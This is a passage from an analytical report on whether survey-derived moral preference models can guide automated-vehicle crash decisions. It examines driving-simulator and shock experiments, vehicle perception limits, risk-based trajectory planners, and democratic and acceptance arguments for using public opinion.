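If drivers' answers and actions are unrelated, the first product is the chance that a driver both names a response that would spare the bus and actually spares it, and the second is the chance that she does neither. Some mismatches would occur even between two surveys of the same drivers. If their answers were as unstable as those to the difficult kidney questions, three or four of the 16 would have changed their answer when asked again. The eight mismatches here are more than that, though the sample is very small.

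It is less clear that the mismatches reflected moral choices. Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge that drivers may not have noticed the school bus, because the truck was heading straight for them. Every driver described the truck swerving towards them, and none described the situation as an ethical choice. The scoring also created some apparent contradictions. Four drivers said that braking was the most ethical response, and 14 of the 16 braked. But the brakes didn't work, so the researchers scored behaviour by steering alone. A driver who braked while steering left, and later said that braking was right, would have counted as acting against her own view.

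Wang, Miller and Zhang (2025), in *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, adapted this scenario to test whether drivers needed more time. Their 31 students drove six versions of it in a desktop simulator at about 35 miles per hour. Either the bus was in front and the truck pulled out from behind it, or the reverse. The two vehicles appeared 4, 5 or 7 seconds ahead, but the rear one always pulled out when it was 2 seconds away. The extra time therefore let drivers look at the vehicles for longer without giving them longer to react. The researchers counted a response as utilitarian if it avoided the bus.

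Averaged over the two arrangements, the share of utilitarian responses was 44% at 4 seconds, 74% at 5 and 61% at 7. Wang and colleagues conclude that more time to process the surroundings leads to more utilitarian choices, although they find the drop between 5 and 7 seconds unexpected. All the students went through the scenarios in the same order, and the results listed in that order suggest another explanation.

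| Order | Vehicle in front | Vehicles appeared | Avoided the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bus | 4 seconds ahead | 65% |
| 2 | Truck | 5 seconds ahead | 65% |
| 3 | Bus | 5 seconds ahead | 84% |
| 4 | Truck | 7 seconds ahead | 32% |
| 5 | Truck | 4 seconds ahead | 23% |
| 6 | Bus | 7 seconds ahead | 90% |

Drivers did better each time with the bus in front and worse each time with the truck in front. This would happen if they gradually settled on one manoeuvre and used it whatever was coming. Going straight on, for example, meant hitting the truck when the bus was in front and the bus when the truck was in front. The students also swerved right about twice as often as left. Pradhan and colleagues' drivers, who had barriers or barrels on their right and met the situation only once, mostly steered left.

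Time alone doesn't explain why simulator results differ so much from those in virtual reality. Even with only 1.2 seconds, Sütfeld and colleagues' participants strongly favoured children, probably because they knew that two obstacles would appear and that they only had to choose a lane. Faulhaber and colleagues' participants had to practise until they could reliably dodge traffic cones. Pradhan and colleagues' drivers, by contrast, first had to realise that they had a choice.

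It is therefore difficult to check a preference model against driving behaviour. Surprise makes an experiment more like a real crash, but a surprised driver may not have seen who was at risk, so it is harder to tell whether she acted on a preference. Warning drivers and repeating the trial give them a chance to act on their views, but make the experiment more like a survey. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that drivers can also pick up a habit through repetition, which looks like a preference in one layout and the opposite preference in another.

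### Real money and real shocks

Drivers in a simulator know that nobody will be hurt, but some experiments outside traffic have introduced consequences that participants believed were real. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people £20 each and let them spend up to £1 in each of 20 rounds to weaken or prevent a painful electric shock to someone else. The researchers told them that any money left at the end could grow up to tenfold. Participants watched recorded video of the shocks, which they thought was live. They kept an average of £12.52. Another 26 people, who read a short description and imagined the choice, said they would keep an average of £1.53.

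Of 88 other people asked to predict the result, 74% wrongly expected participants to do less harm when the money and shocks were real.

Most of the gap seems to come from how little the short description conveyed, rather than from the stakes being real. In a further experiment, fifteen people went through the whole procedure, including meeting the other person and feeling a sample shock, but with imaginary money and imaginary shocks. They kept about as much as people in the real version. With so few participants, the comparison could have missed a difference of a few pounds, but not one of £11. The result is encouraging for survey researchers, who can write fuller descriptions but can't put respondents in real crashes. However, different people took part in each version, so the study can't show whether a person's answer predicts her own behaviour.

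Bostyn and colleagues (2018) pointed out that nobody had confirmed that people choose differently in virtual reality because it is more lifelike. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* compared choices in a hypothetical dilemma with choices in one that participants believed was real. All 208 participants first answered hypothetical dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Some then faced a machine that they believed would shock five mice in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to shock a single mouse instead. The others only read a description of the mouse dilemma. The shocks were fake.

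Quinlan and Cohen (2025) report in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that 34% of people who only read about the mice said they would let the five be shocked, while 16% of those who faced real mice did so. Participants' earlier answers about human victims did not predict whether they pressed the real button, but did predict how they felt about pressing it. According to the British Psychological Society's summary, *Psychology's favourite moral thought experiment doesn't predict real-world behaviour*, people who had favoured sacrificing one to save more pressed the button faster and with less doubt.

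This was a hard test of whether survey answers predict behaviour, because participants answered questions about killing people but the real choice was about hurting mice. A fairer test would have asked each person about the mice before showing them the cages. After other researchers reanalysed the data, Bostyn and colleagues (2019) acknowledged that their evidence was "far from conclusive".

Quinlan and Cohen argue that the difference between 34% and 16% needn't mean that people reasoned differently in front of real mice. The setting may simply have lowered the threshold at which they were willing to act. In a logit model, that would again be a change in the constant:

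- Reading about the mice: ln(0.66 / 0.34) = 0.66
- Facing the mice: ln(0.84 / 0.16) = 1.66

The constant rises by 1.0. Nobody has measured such a shift for crash dilemmas, but in the Swedish rockfall model, each passenger changes the score by about 0.4, so a shift of 1.0 would move the threshold for swerving by two or three passengers. The model could have every attribute weight right and still make the wrong decision in every case between the old threshold and the new one.

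A more recent experiment replaced the mice with people. In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn describes how he and his colleagues first asked hundreds of participants about hypothetical dilemmas. Two weeks later, each participant entered a room where three volunteers sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of them would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant walked up to the third and pressed a button on that person's shoulder. This time the shocks were real. Participants' earlier answers predicted their choices, but Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest".

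A modest correlation between what people say and what they do doesn't help much in predicting how one person will act. Suppose that half of all participants say they would redirect the shock, half do redirect it, and the correlation between answers and actions is 0.2, a figure chosen only for illustration. Then 60% of people would act as they had said, compared with 50% if their answers and actions were unrelated.

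After watching the volunteers receive the first shock, the participants faced the same choice again. Many reversed their decision, and a person's first choice did not predict their second. Many of these reversals had a reason, unlike those in repeated surveys. Some participants wanted to spread the pain fairly, so they shocked whoever had escaped the first time. Others had thought from the start that suffering alone was worse than suffering in company. A model whose only attribute is the number of people hurt would treat choices made for these reasons as noise.

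The link between survey answers and real choices can last for years. For *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) recruited 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas online four or five years earlier. They saw bags of money on the tracks, each representing another participant's $1 bonus, and decided whether to divert the trolley. One randomly chosen scenario affected the actual bonuses. Their old answers predicted these choices to a statistically significant degree, but the link could still be weak, because Dickinson chose a sample large enough to detect a predictor that explains only about 2% of the variation. The new task also looked much like the old one, with a similar picture and the same lever, and no participant had to watch anybody suffer.

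### Crash records and car purchases

Evidence from real roads would avoid some of these problems. Many cars have an event data recorder, which saves the car's speed and braking, and sometimes its steering, for the last few seconds before a crash. Researchers also fit volunteers' cars with cameras and sensors, which record both crashes and near-crashes. Near-crashes matter because crash data alone leave out drivers who avoided a crash.

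These records can show that a driver swerved left half a second before impact, but not why. To infer a preference, an analyst would need to know who was in each possible path, whether the driver had seen them, and whether she could have steered differently. Cameras facing the road and the driver would help with some of this. The analyst would also need many similar incidents in which only the people at risk differed. If drivers swerved around a pedestrian as often when a cyclist was in the next lane as when it was empty, they might be indifferent to the cyclist, or they might never have looked. The records are better suited to measuring how drivers perform, such as how soon they brake and whether they steer at all. They could also show how often a driver has a real choice about whom to hit, and from that a designer could judge how much the preference model matters.

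Car buyers have time to think and spend their own money, but a single purchase can fit very different attitudes to trading one's own safety against other people's. A heavier car may protect the buyer's family better in a collision while putting people in lighter cars at greater risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that the heavier of two equally priced cars lowers the family's risk of death by 4 in 100,000 and raises the risk to others by 2 in 100,000. A buyer who cares only about her family would choose it, and so would one who values every life equally, because the total risk falls.

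A purchase would be informative only if the car endangered others more than it protected the buyer. The buyer would also have to know about both effects, and the analyst would have to separate them from the buyer's other reasons for choosing the car, such as space or towing capacity. Even then, purchases would show what people choose for themselves, while a car designer needs a rule for all cars, and the surveys of purchase intentions suggest that a person may want a rule for all cars that she wouldn't choose for her own.

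### If crash behaviour is only a reflex

A preference model could fail the behavioural check that Gros and colleagues call for because drivers in a surprise crash hit people who would have been spared under the model. A supporter of the model could reply that a driver who swerves by reflex to avoid a truck and hits a bus hasn't shown that she would rather hit buses. In Pradhan and colleagues' study, ten drivers did not wish they had responded differently, and most of them felt they had no other option. Most of the other six wished they had driven more slowly or paid more attention. They seem to have thought of the crash as a failure of driving rather than a decision about whom to harm.

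There is a good defence of the survey even if drivers don't do what they say in it. Respondents say what a car should do, and a person can sincerely endorse a rule that she would be too slow or too frightened to follow.

But if behaviour in a crash reveals no preference, it can't confirm the model either. Faulhaber and colleagues argue that their results provide a basis for programming cars because they describe how human drivers would behave, and "therefore what is seen fit". They raise the possibility that this kind of reasoning is a fallacy, since what people do may not be what they ought to do. A more practical objection is that their participants could act on their moral views because they had been trained, had been warned and had four seconds. Those conditions make the experiment much like a survey, so the agreement between the two is unsurprising and is weak evidence of what people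 would do in a real crash. A supporter of the model can't count the matches from virtual reality as validation and dismiss the mismatches from surprise crashes as reflex, unless she said beforehand which conditions would make a fair test.

Researchers can test whether a reaction is a reflex by keeping the road the same and swapping the people at risk. If drivers steer the same way regardless, their steering can't reflect a preference between those people. Wang and colleagues' experiment comes close to this test. If the student drivers had ignored which vehicle was the bus, and each manoeuvre counted as utilitarian in one arrangement but not in the other, the average utilitarian shares for the two arrangements would add up to 100%. They were 80% and 40%, or about 120% in total. On this reading, attention to the bus raised the share of utilitarian responses by about ten points, and the road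 layout moved it by about twenty in either direction. The ten-point figure may be too high, because the paper also counts driving off the road as utilitarian. The students therefore responded mostly to the layout, and their behaviour shows at most a modest sign of a preference.

The reflex defence also covers only some of the evidence. The people who chose whom to shock in Bostyn's experiment had time to walk across a room, and could explain their decisions afterwards. FeldmanHall and colleagues' participants made 20 choices at their own pace. A supporter of surveys could say that money tempted FeldmanHall's participants to fall short of their own standards, and that a car should follow those standards. That argument doesn't apply to Bostyn's participants, who weren't choosing between their own gain and someone else's pain. Their earlier answers predicted their choices poorly at least partly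 because the hypothetical questions had left out details of the real situation, such as whether a person would suffer alone. A crash survey could leave out something equally important.

A designer who accepts the reflex defence therefore cannot also claim that real crash behaviour supports the model, and must justify it another way. She might argue that people still endorse the model after seeing what it would do in particular crashes. The follow-up study that Gros and colleagues plan could test that, if it shows respondents the model's decisions in enough detail for them to notice what the original questions omitted.

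## Can a vehicle measure what the model needs to know?

Even if people endorsed everything a preference model would do, a car could apply the model only by estimating its inputs in the moments before a crash. Survey respondents don't have to estimate them. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues, 2023) quotes the Moral Machine's creators admitting that the site's assumption of complete certainty about the people and the outcomes was "technologically unrealistic".

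### How a vehicle chooses a path

An automated vehicle repeats the same few steps many times a second. Perception software turns the sensor readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and prediction software estimates where each object could go over the next few seconds. The planner then generates candidate trajectories, which are paths with a speed at every point, and assigns each one penalties for factors such as collision risk, discomfort and delay. The car follows the trajectory with the lowest total penalty until the next cycle. One robotaxi system makes new predictions every 100 milliseconds and looks up to eight seconds ahead, according to kvynlim's unofficial summary, *Zoox Autonomous Vehicle Technology Stack*.

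Developers divide these steps differently. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large neural network that combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data, predicts other road users' behaviour and generates trajectories, which separate software then verifies. Aurora's *AI Alignment* describes a "Proposer-Ranker" design, in which one component proposes a broad set of behaviours and another ranks them. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner from the developer Motional that searches for safe candidate trajectories and picks the one that a learned scoring function rates as most like human driving.

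A preference model could be added to any design that scores separate candidates, as another term in the score. It is less clear where it would fit in Tesla's system, which is a single network trained from sensor inputs through to the controls, according to Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*.

### When a collision is imminent

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the company's verification layer a "hard backstop" against any trajectory that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Neither this post nor the earlier one explains what the car does when every trajectory risks a collision, or whether it ever weighs one person's risk against another's. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also has a separate collision checker that can veto a planned trajectory (The Next Web, 2026), but a veto helps only if the car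 has a better alternative.

Developers disclose more about how they judge a car's performance in these situations. Waymo (2026) has introduced a computer model of a careful, competent driver who brakes, swerves or does both, and compares its cars' collision avoidance with the model's. But a car could meet this standard for avoiding crashes without having any rule for choosing between victims.

A recent crash shows how little time a vehicle can have to assess a pedestrian. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a queueing car and crossed quickly behind a stopped SUV. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports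 that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. She reported minor injuries. At 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, slowing by that much takes about 0.6 seconds and three metres. Any module that used her age or her share of the blame would have had to estimate it in that time.

Waymo adds that, according to its model, a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects to this kind of comparison because a careful driver adjusts to visible risks before anyone is in the way. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. If Koopman is right, the car's most important decision was how fast to drive past the school, and it made that decision before anyone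 was in its path.

### The survey's attributes, one by one

The number of people has the best survey evidence of any attribute, and a car can often count the people it can see. But it can't see people behind an SUV and may not have a good view inside other vehicles, so it may be unable to distinguish a bus carrying one person from a bus carrying fifty. The Wall Street Journal's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024) reports that cars can also have trouble distinguishing people from mannequins, humanoid delivery robots and advertisements showing people. It cites the philosopher Peter Singer's point that some systems detect dark-skinned pedestrians less reliably. That error would repeatedly undercount the same group, so it would not average out over many crashes.

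The Swedish rockfall weights show what one missed person can do. With five passengers in the car and two adults on the crossing, the simple logit model favours continuing into the rock by a small margin:

`1.366 - (5 × 0.405) + (2 × 0.382) = 0.105`

If one pedestrian is hidden behind the other, the car counts only one and the result is -0.277. The car therefore swerves to save five people and kills two pedestrians instead of the one it counted.

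Age is harder to measure. Height separates most small children from most adults, but the Dutch ethical goal function also requires the car to distinguish adults of different ages, and a camera may capture only a brief view of someone's back. Tolmeijer and colleagues doubt that a car could always recognise such features in time. Even if it could, the law may forbid it to use them.

For injury severity, a car can make a rough statistical estimate. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, start with delta-v, the change in a road user's velocity during the collision. Waymo calls it one of the most important predictors of injury in crashes between vehicles. For road user A in a collision with B, with masses m, speeds v and an angle α between their directions, it is:

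`Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² - 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)`

Suppose a 2,000 kg car travelling at 30 mph hits an 80 kg pedestrian who is crossing at 3 mph. The pedestrian's velocity changes by about 29 mph and the car's by about 1 mph, which is why the pedestrian is the one who gets hurt. Geisslinger and colleagues then convert delta-v into a harm value between 0 and 1:

`H = 1 / (1 + exp(c0 - c1·Δv - c_area))`

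The coefficients were estimated from US crash records, with separate equations for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The term c_area depends on where the impact lands. H is the probability of an injury that doctors would class as serious or worse.

This estimate describes an average person. Two pedestrians hit at the same speed can fare very differently, partly because of their age, which Geisslinger and colleagues leave out on purpose. H also can't provide the input the Dutch function needs. That function puts a gap of 1.15 between a severe injury and a death, but H combines the two because Geisslinger and colleagues chose not to judge whether death is worse than a life-long injury.

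Legality is the easiest attribute to measure, at least for the car's own actions, because the car can check them against maps, lane markings and signals. Aurora treats the clearest traffic rules as conditions that its software must always meet, but points out that a traffic code doesn't settle questions such as how quickly to slow down when another driver cuts in. A designer would also have to sort violations into the minor, moderate and severe ones that the Dutch function requires, because a traffic code doesn't do so.

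To estimate blame, Geisslinger and colleagues propose calculating the area that each road user could reach without breaking a traffic rule. If a possible collision lies outside that area but the person could physically get there, the software counts the person as responsible. A vehicle can measure this kind of rule-breaking, but can't use it to distinguish a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly from one who is running for her life, an example that Geisslinger and colleagues take from the philosopher Antti Kauppinen. Survey respondents might think that difference matters a great deal. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, might detect some of the context, but Waymo says these models are too slow for real-time control.

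No sensor can measure psychological harm, because most of it hasn't happened yet. The car could estimate distress from the severity of injuries, but it would then be counting physical harm twice.

### How a small error can reverse the choice

Safety recalls show that deployed software has both underestimated and overestimated the risk of a collision. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*, Zoox reported that above 40 mph its cars could make an "inaccurately confident" prediction of another vehicle's behaviour and be unable to avoid a crash. NHTSA also describes a recall of Zoox software that had wrongly predicted collisions and braked too hard.

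Suppose a car can brake in its lane, where two pedestrians are crossing, or swerve towards a cyclist. All the numbers here are invented. As in the report's first worked example, each death lowers an option's score by 0.8, and leaving the lane lowers it by 0.6. If any collision kills everyone the car hits, the score for staying is -0.8 × 2 × the chance of hitting the pedestrians, and the score for swerving is -0.8 × the chance of hitting the cyclist, minus 0.6.

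| | Chance of hitting the pedestrians | Chance of hitting the cyclist | Score for staying | Score for swerving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car's estimate | 60% | 40% | -0.96 | -0.92 | Swerve |
| True values | 55% | 45% | -0.88 | -0.96 | Stay |

An error of five percentage points in each probability is enough to send the car towards the cyclist.

This example is close to a tie, and clearer cases can withstand more error. Suppose the errors in the two probabilities are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The car would make the wrong choice about 41% of the time when the true gap between the scores is 0.04, 13% of the time when it is 0.2, and less than 1% of the time when it is 0.5. Measurement error therefore causes the most wrong choices in close cases, where survey answers are also least stable. The estimates also change with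 every planning cycle, so in a close case the car could begin to swerve and then change back, which might be worse than either choice.

The example also implicitly assumes that a 50% chance of a death counts exactly half as much as a certain death. A survey in which every death is certain can't test this assumption, and de Melo and colleagues' experiments suggest that people don't respond to risk so simply.

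### A planner that works with risk

Geisslinger and colleagues avoid the mismatch by building a planner around risk from the start. They define a person's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause:

`R = p × H`

A neural network predicts where other road users will be, as a bell-shaped distribution around the most likely path. The planner uses this to calculate the collision probability p for every road user at each moment of each candidate trajectory. The chances of hitting the same person at successive moments aren't independent, so the planner uses the highest value of p × H along the trajectory instead of adding up the values.

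The planner then sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity. One test is whether a trajectory exceeds a maximum acceptable risk. A car behind a group of cyclists might have to stay there because overtaking would exceed the limit. The planner always chooses from the best level available, so it still selects a trajectory when none is acceptable. Among valid trajectories, it adds up penalties for risk, discomfort and delay. If none is valid, it considers only risk. Waymo's posts leave out this kind of explicit rule for the worst case.

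The cost of risk is itself a weighted sum:

`J_risk = wB·J_B + wE·J_E + wM·J_M - wB·J_R`

- J_B is the average risk across all road users.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, so it favours spreading risk equally.
- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, and it gives priority to whoever would be worst off. The planner raises it to a power to stop remote possibilities from dominating.
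- J_R reduces the weight on the risk of road users who are responsible for the danger, though never to zero.

The weights on these principles can change the car's behaviour in ways that aren't obvious. In this invented example, a passenger and a cyclist are at risk, neither is responsible, the worst possible harm is the same on both paths, and the principles have equal weights.

| | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average (J_B) | Difference (J_E) | Sum |
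|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Path 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

The planner chooses path 2, which makes the passenger worse off and helps nobody. Path 2 might take the vehicle closer to a lorry without giving the cyclist any more room. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. With two people, the problem arises whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on average risk, unless differences in comfort or delay outweigh the effect.

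Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. The other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility term. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner put much less risk on pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish one did, while the risk to the car was similar or slightly higher.

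This partly tests whether the planner reduces the quantity it was built to reduce. The accidents in the simulation are better evidence, because they depend on what other road users did rather than on what the planner predicted. In those accidents, total harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to unavoidable inaccuracies in modelling risk and to the small number of accidents. Whether or not they are right, the simulation shows that the planner works as designed, but not that it would protect pedestrians better on the road.

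### Where the weights could come from

The equal weights in the simulation were only an example. Geisslinger and colleagues want a social consensus to set the weights and the maximum acceptable risk, and propose user studies as the next step. They also suggest the settings could differ between countries or even individuals. Letting each owner choose would be risky for everyone else, because Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents wanted other people's cars to minimise deaths but wanted their own cars to protect them.

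Existing crash surveys can't supply these weights. They measure how much respondents care about factors such as a second pedestrian or a red light, whereas setting the weights requires knowing how much extra total risk people would accept to spread risk more evenly. A discrete choice experiment could measure that directly by having respondents choose between pairs of paths like those in the table. But the risk in passing a cyclist is tiny compared with the 10% to 90% risks that De Melo and colleagues used, and respondents may have no useful intuition about whether three in ten million is much worse than two.

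Developers can also derive the weights from human driving rather than from surveys. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, wrote that cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems", and that training on human data teaches them values "aligned with what humans value", according to Briefly. Motional ranks trajectories by a score that includes human-likeness, safety and comfort. These preferences are revealed in ordinary driving rather than in emergencies, so they avoid some of the problems with simulated crashes. But human driving also reveals bad values. The World Economic Forum's *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars* (2018) cites a study in Portland in which twice as many cars passed Black pedestrians waiting to cross as passed white ones. A car trained on those drivers could learn to do the same, and the bias would not appear in any explicit weight.

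### Do crash dilemmas matter?

Some critics think autonomous vehicles don't need weights for crash dilemmas. De Freitas and colleagues (2021) argue in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* that these dilemmas are too rare to guide design, and that a car could hardly tell when it was in one. To know this, it would have to be sure that every path led to harm and still have enough control to choose between them.

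Simple physics supports the critics at city speeds. Suppose a car can brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate sideways at 7 m/s², and has to move two metres sideways to miss someone.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to swerve clear |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 3.6 m | 5.7 m |
| 30 mph | 11 m | 10 m |
| 50 mph | 31 m | 17 m |

At 17 mph, a car that is too close to a person to stop is also too close to swerve clear, so it has no real choice about whom to hit. At 30 mph, it has a choice only if the person appears within a band about a metre deep, where the car can't stop but can still swerve clear. At 50 mph, the band is 14 metres deep, and it is deeper on a slippery road. These figures are rough, since a car can't reach full braking or sideways acceleration instantly, but they suggest that dilemmas occur mostly on fast roads, in bad weather or when brakes fail.

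Crash records also suggest that dilemmas are rare, although they don't show how rare. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* counts 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, and judges that Waymo probably couldn't have prevented most of them. But a crash can be unpreventable without being a dilemma. For example, a car that another driver hits from behind doesn't have to choose a victim.

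Robinson, Smyth and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions*, reply that these situations are "rare but not impossible", and that braking in a straight line is itself a policy that someone has to defend. They ask whether people would accept a car hitting a child when it could have swerved into a wall. This is a good reason to have some rule, but little reason to have a detailed one. If the car can't reliably tell how old someone is or who is to blame in the time available, a rule that uses this information may do worse than one that relies only on speed and distance.

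Better roads can remove some dilemmas. Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) argues that a car would never have to choose between hitting a cyclist and hitting an oncoming vehicle if the cyclist had a lane that cars couldn't physically enter.

### Small risks in ordinary driving

The better reply to the critics is that a car distributes risk even when nobody is about to crash. When it overtakes a cyclist, moving left gives her more room but brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. The difference in risk is tiny for one manoeuvre but adds up across a fleet. To use invented figures, if passing 20 centimetres closer raised a cyclist's chance of serious injury by one in ten million, a fleet that overtook cyclists 100 million times a year would seriously injure about ten more of them each year.

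The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, a critic of crash dilemmas, gives related examples from everyday driving, such as how much to slow down for a crosswalk with poor visibility, when slowing protects pedestrians but delays everyone else. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) takes up his examples and reports interviews with 18 experts, 12 of them academics. The interviews concerned a commuter with an important meeting whose automated car is stuck behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The other lane is empty, but double yellow lines forbid crossing into it.

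Experts who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Those who thought it should overtake gave more reasons, including traffic flow, the passenger's frustration and the stress to a cyclist of having a car close behind. The only expert who said outright that the car should stay behind was also the only one with a background in the law on automated vehicles. The researchers had asked what would happen next, not what should happen, and only some experts volunteered an opinion on what was right, so the answers can't be counted as a vote of 17 to one.

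Suryana and colleagues conclude that the experts consistently put safety first and thought a car could break the law for a good enough reason. But putting safety first doesn't settle this case, because some experts thought crossing the line was dangerous and others thought holding up traffic was. Choosing between the two manoeuvres requires an estimate of how much risk each creates and for whom, which has to come from crash data rather than a survey.

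Once the risks are known, a survey could help with trade-offs such as how long a passenger should wait to spare a cyclist a given amount of risk. A preference model for that decision would need the passing distance, the speeds and the expected delay, which a car can measure or predict far better than a stranger's age or whether that person is to blame. The crash surveys didn't cover such trade-offs, so their weights can't be used to make them.

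## Would accurate prediction justify acting on the result?

Suppose a car could measure everything a preference model needs, and the model predicted every person's answer to every crash dilemma. A designer would know what people say a car should do. She would still need further premises to conclude that the car should do it, and a better model couldn't provide them.

Supporters of survey-derived rules usually rely on three arguments. The first is that philosophers haven't agreed on a moral theory that a programmer could write down, so the rule has to come from somewhere else. The second is that in a democracy, the public is the obvious source for a rule that everyone must live with. The third is that a rule people dislike could discourage them from using a technology that might save many lives.

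### No agreed moral theory

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) say that the lack of formally specified ethical principles is arguably the main obstacle to automating ethical decisions. They propose combining people's opinions instead of relying on such principles.

Philosophers who disagree about whether only consequences matter can still agree that a car shouldn't single out homeless people to hit. In *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019), Abby Everett Jaques treats the moral equality of persons as a minimum requirement in moral and political theory. A designer could use that requirement to exclude some personal attributes from the car's decisions without choosing a complete moral theory. The view that a car should follow majority opinion is also a moral principle, and philosophers disagree about it too.

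Noothigattu and colleagues also quote the argument that combining opinions may give a morally better result than any one person's judgment, because individual mistakes cancel out. This works for mistakes that differ from person to person. Suppose a question has a right answer, and 101 people answer independently, each with a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if a common prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40%, it will be wrong about 98% of the time.

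### Public acceptance

An advantage of the acceptance argument is that it doesn't depend on the public being right. *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out* points out that people can refuse to use a machine whose ethics they dislike, so even the best moral program would do no good if it clashed with users' preferences. If automated cars are much safer than human drivers, a worse rule that people accept could save more lives than a better one, because more people would use the cars.

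The acceptance argument is a good reason to measure public opinion, but it justifies using the results only to exclude programs that people won't tolerate. It leaves the choice among the others open. Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's creators, said much the same in Libération's *Voitures autonomes* (2017), explaining that the team wanted to anticipate public outrage after crashes, not to make legislators follow the public will as its simulator measured it. Dumouchel (2019), in *Philosophy and the Politics of Moral Machines*, calls the experiment essentially a market survey about the acceptance of a dangerous technology. He means this as a criticism, but someone who relies on the acceptance argument could agree with the description.

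Defending these models on the grounds that people must accept the cars would still require a survey of what people would buy. Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents were less willing to buy the cars they judged more moral, so a model could predict every moral judgment perfectly and still predict sales poorly. The argument also gives most weight to people who can opt out, mainly buyers and passengers, since pedestrians can't opt out of other people's cars. Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, raise the possibility that the project itself makes people less willing to accept the technology.

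### Democratic legitimacy

A vote usually has authority because voters know what they are deciding, can argue about it beforehand and can reverse it later. The Moral Machine's visitors chose to take part in what its creators called a serious game. Noothigattu and colleagues say that the site was originally meant to help understand how people make ethical decisions, and that they began their own work after realising the data could also be used to automate those decisions. This new use is related to the site's original question, since the site did ask what a car should do, but answering that question is very different from voting.

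Real democracies also limit what a majority can do. Jaques cites the US Constitution, which protects minorities because majority preferences are not a reliable guide to what should be done. The philosopher Hubert Etienne goes further in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, a talk at Oxford, where he considers theories of computational social choice a great danger to democracies. Researchers in that field design algorithms for combining individual preferences into collective decisions.

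A legislature could supply much of the missing authority by debating and then enacting a scoring function, as *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* describes. The function's authority would then come from its enactment, so a legislature could just as legitimately enact a rule that predicts survey answers badly.

### A vote among models

Noothigattu and colleagues' system is the most developed attempt to turn Moral Machine answers into something like a vote. It has four steps.

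1. People compare pairs of outcomes. The researchers used 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine.
2. The system fits a separate set of weights to each visitor's answers. The 23 features include the number of each type of character, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.
3. It averages each weight across all the visitors to produce a single summary model.
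4. In a crash, it uses the summary model to work out how the population would rank the available actions, then applies a voting rule to those rankings. The researchers intend this only for cases where technical ways of avoiding the dilemma have failed and the law doesn't settle what to do.

The car can calculate each action's summary score, a weighted sum, and choose the action with the highest score instead of holding a vote. The paper proves that, with this kind of model, this action wins or ties for first under any voting rule that treats all the options alike and never penalises one for gaining support. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions.

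This makes the system fast, but the important decision about how to combine people's views now comes in step 3. Step 4 uses an imaginary electorate described by the averaged weights and does not use the 1.3 million separate models. Noothigattu and colleagues would ideally have matched the average of all the visitors' predicted rankings, but they found no straightforward way to calculate it, so they matched the average scores instead.

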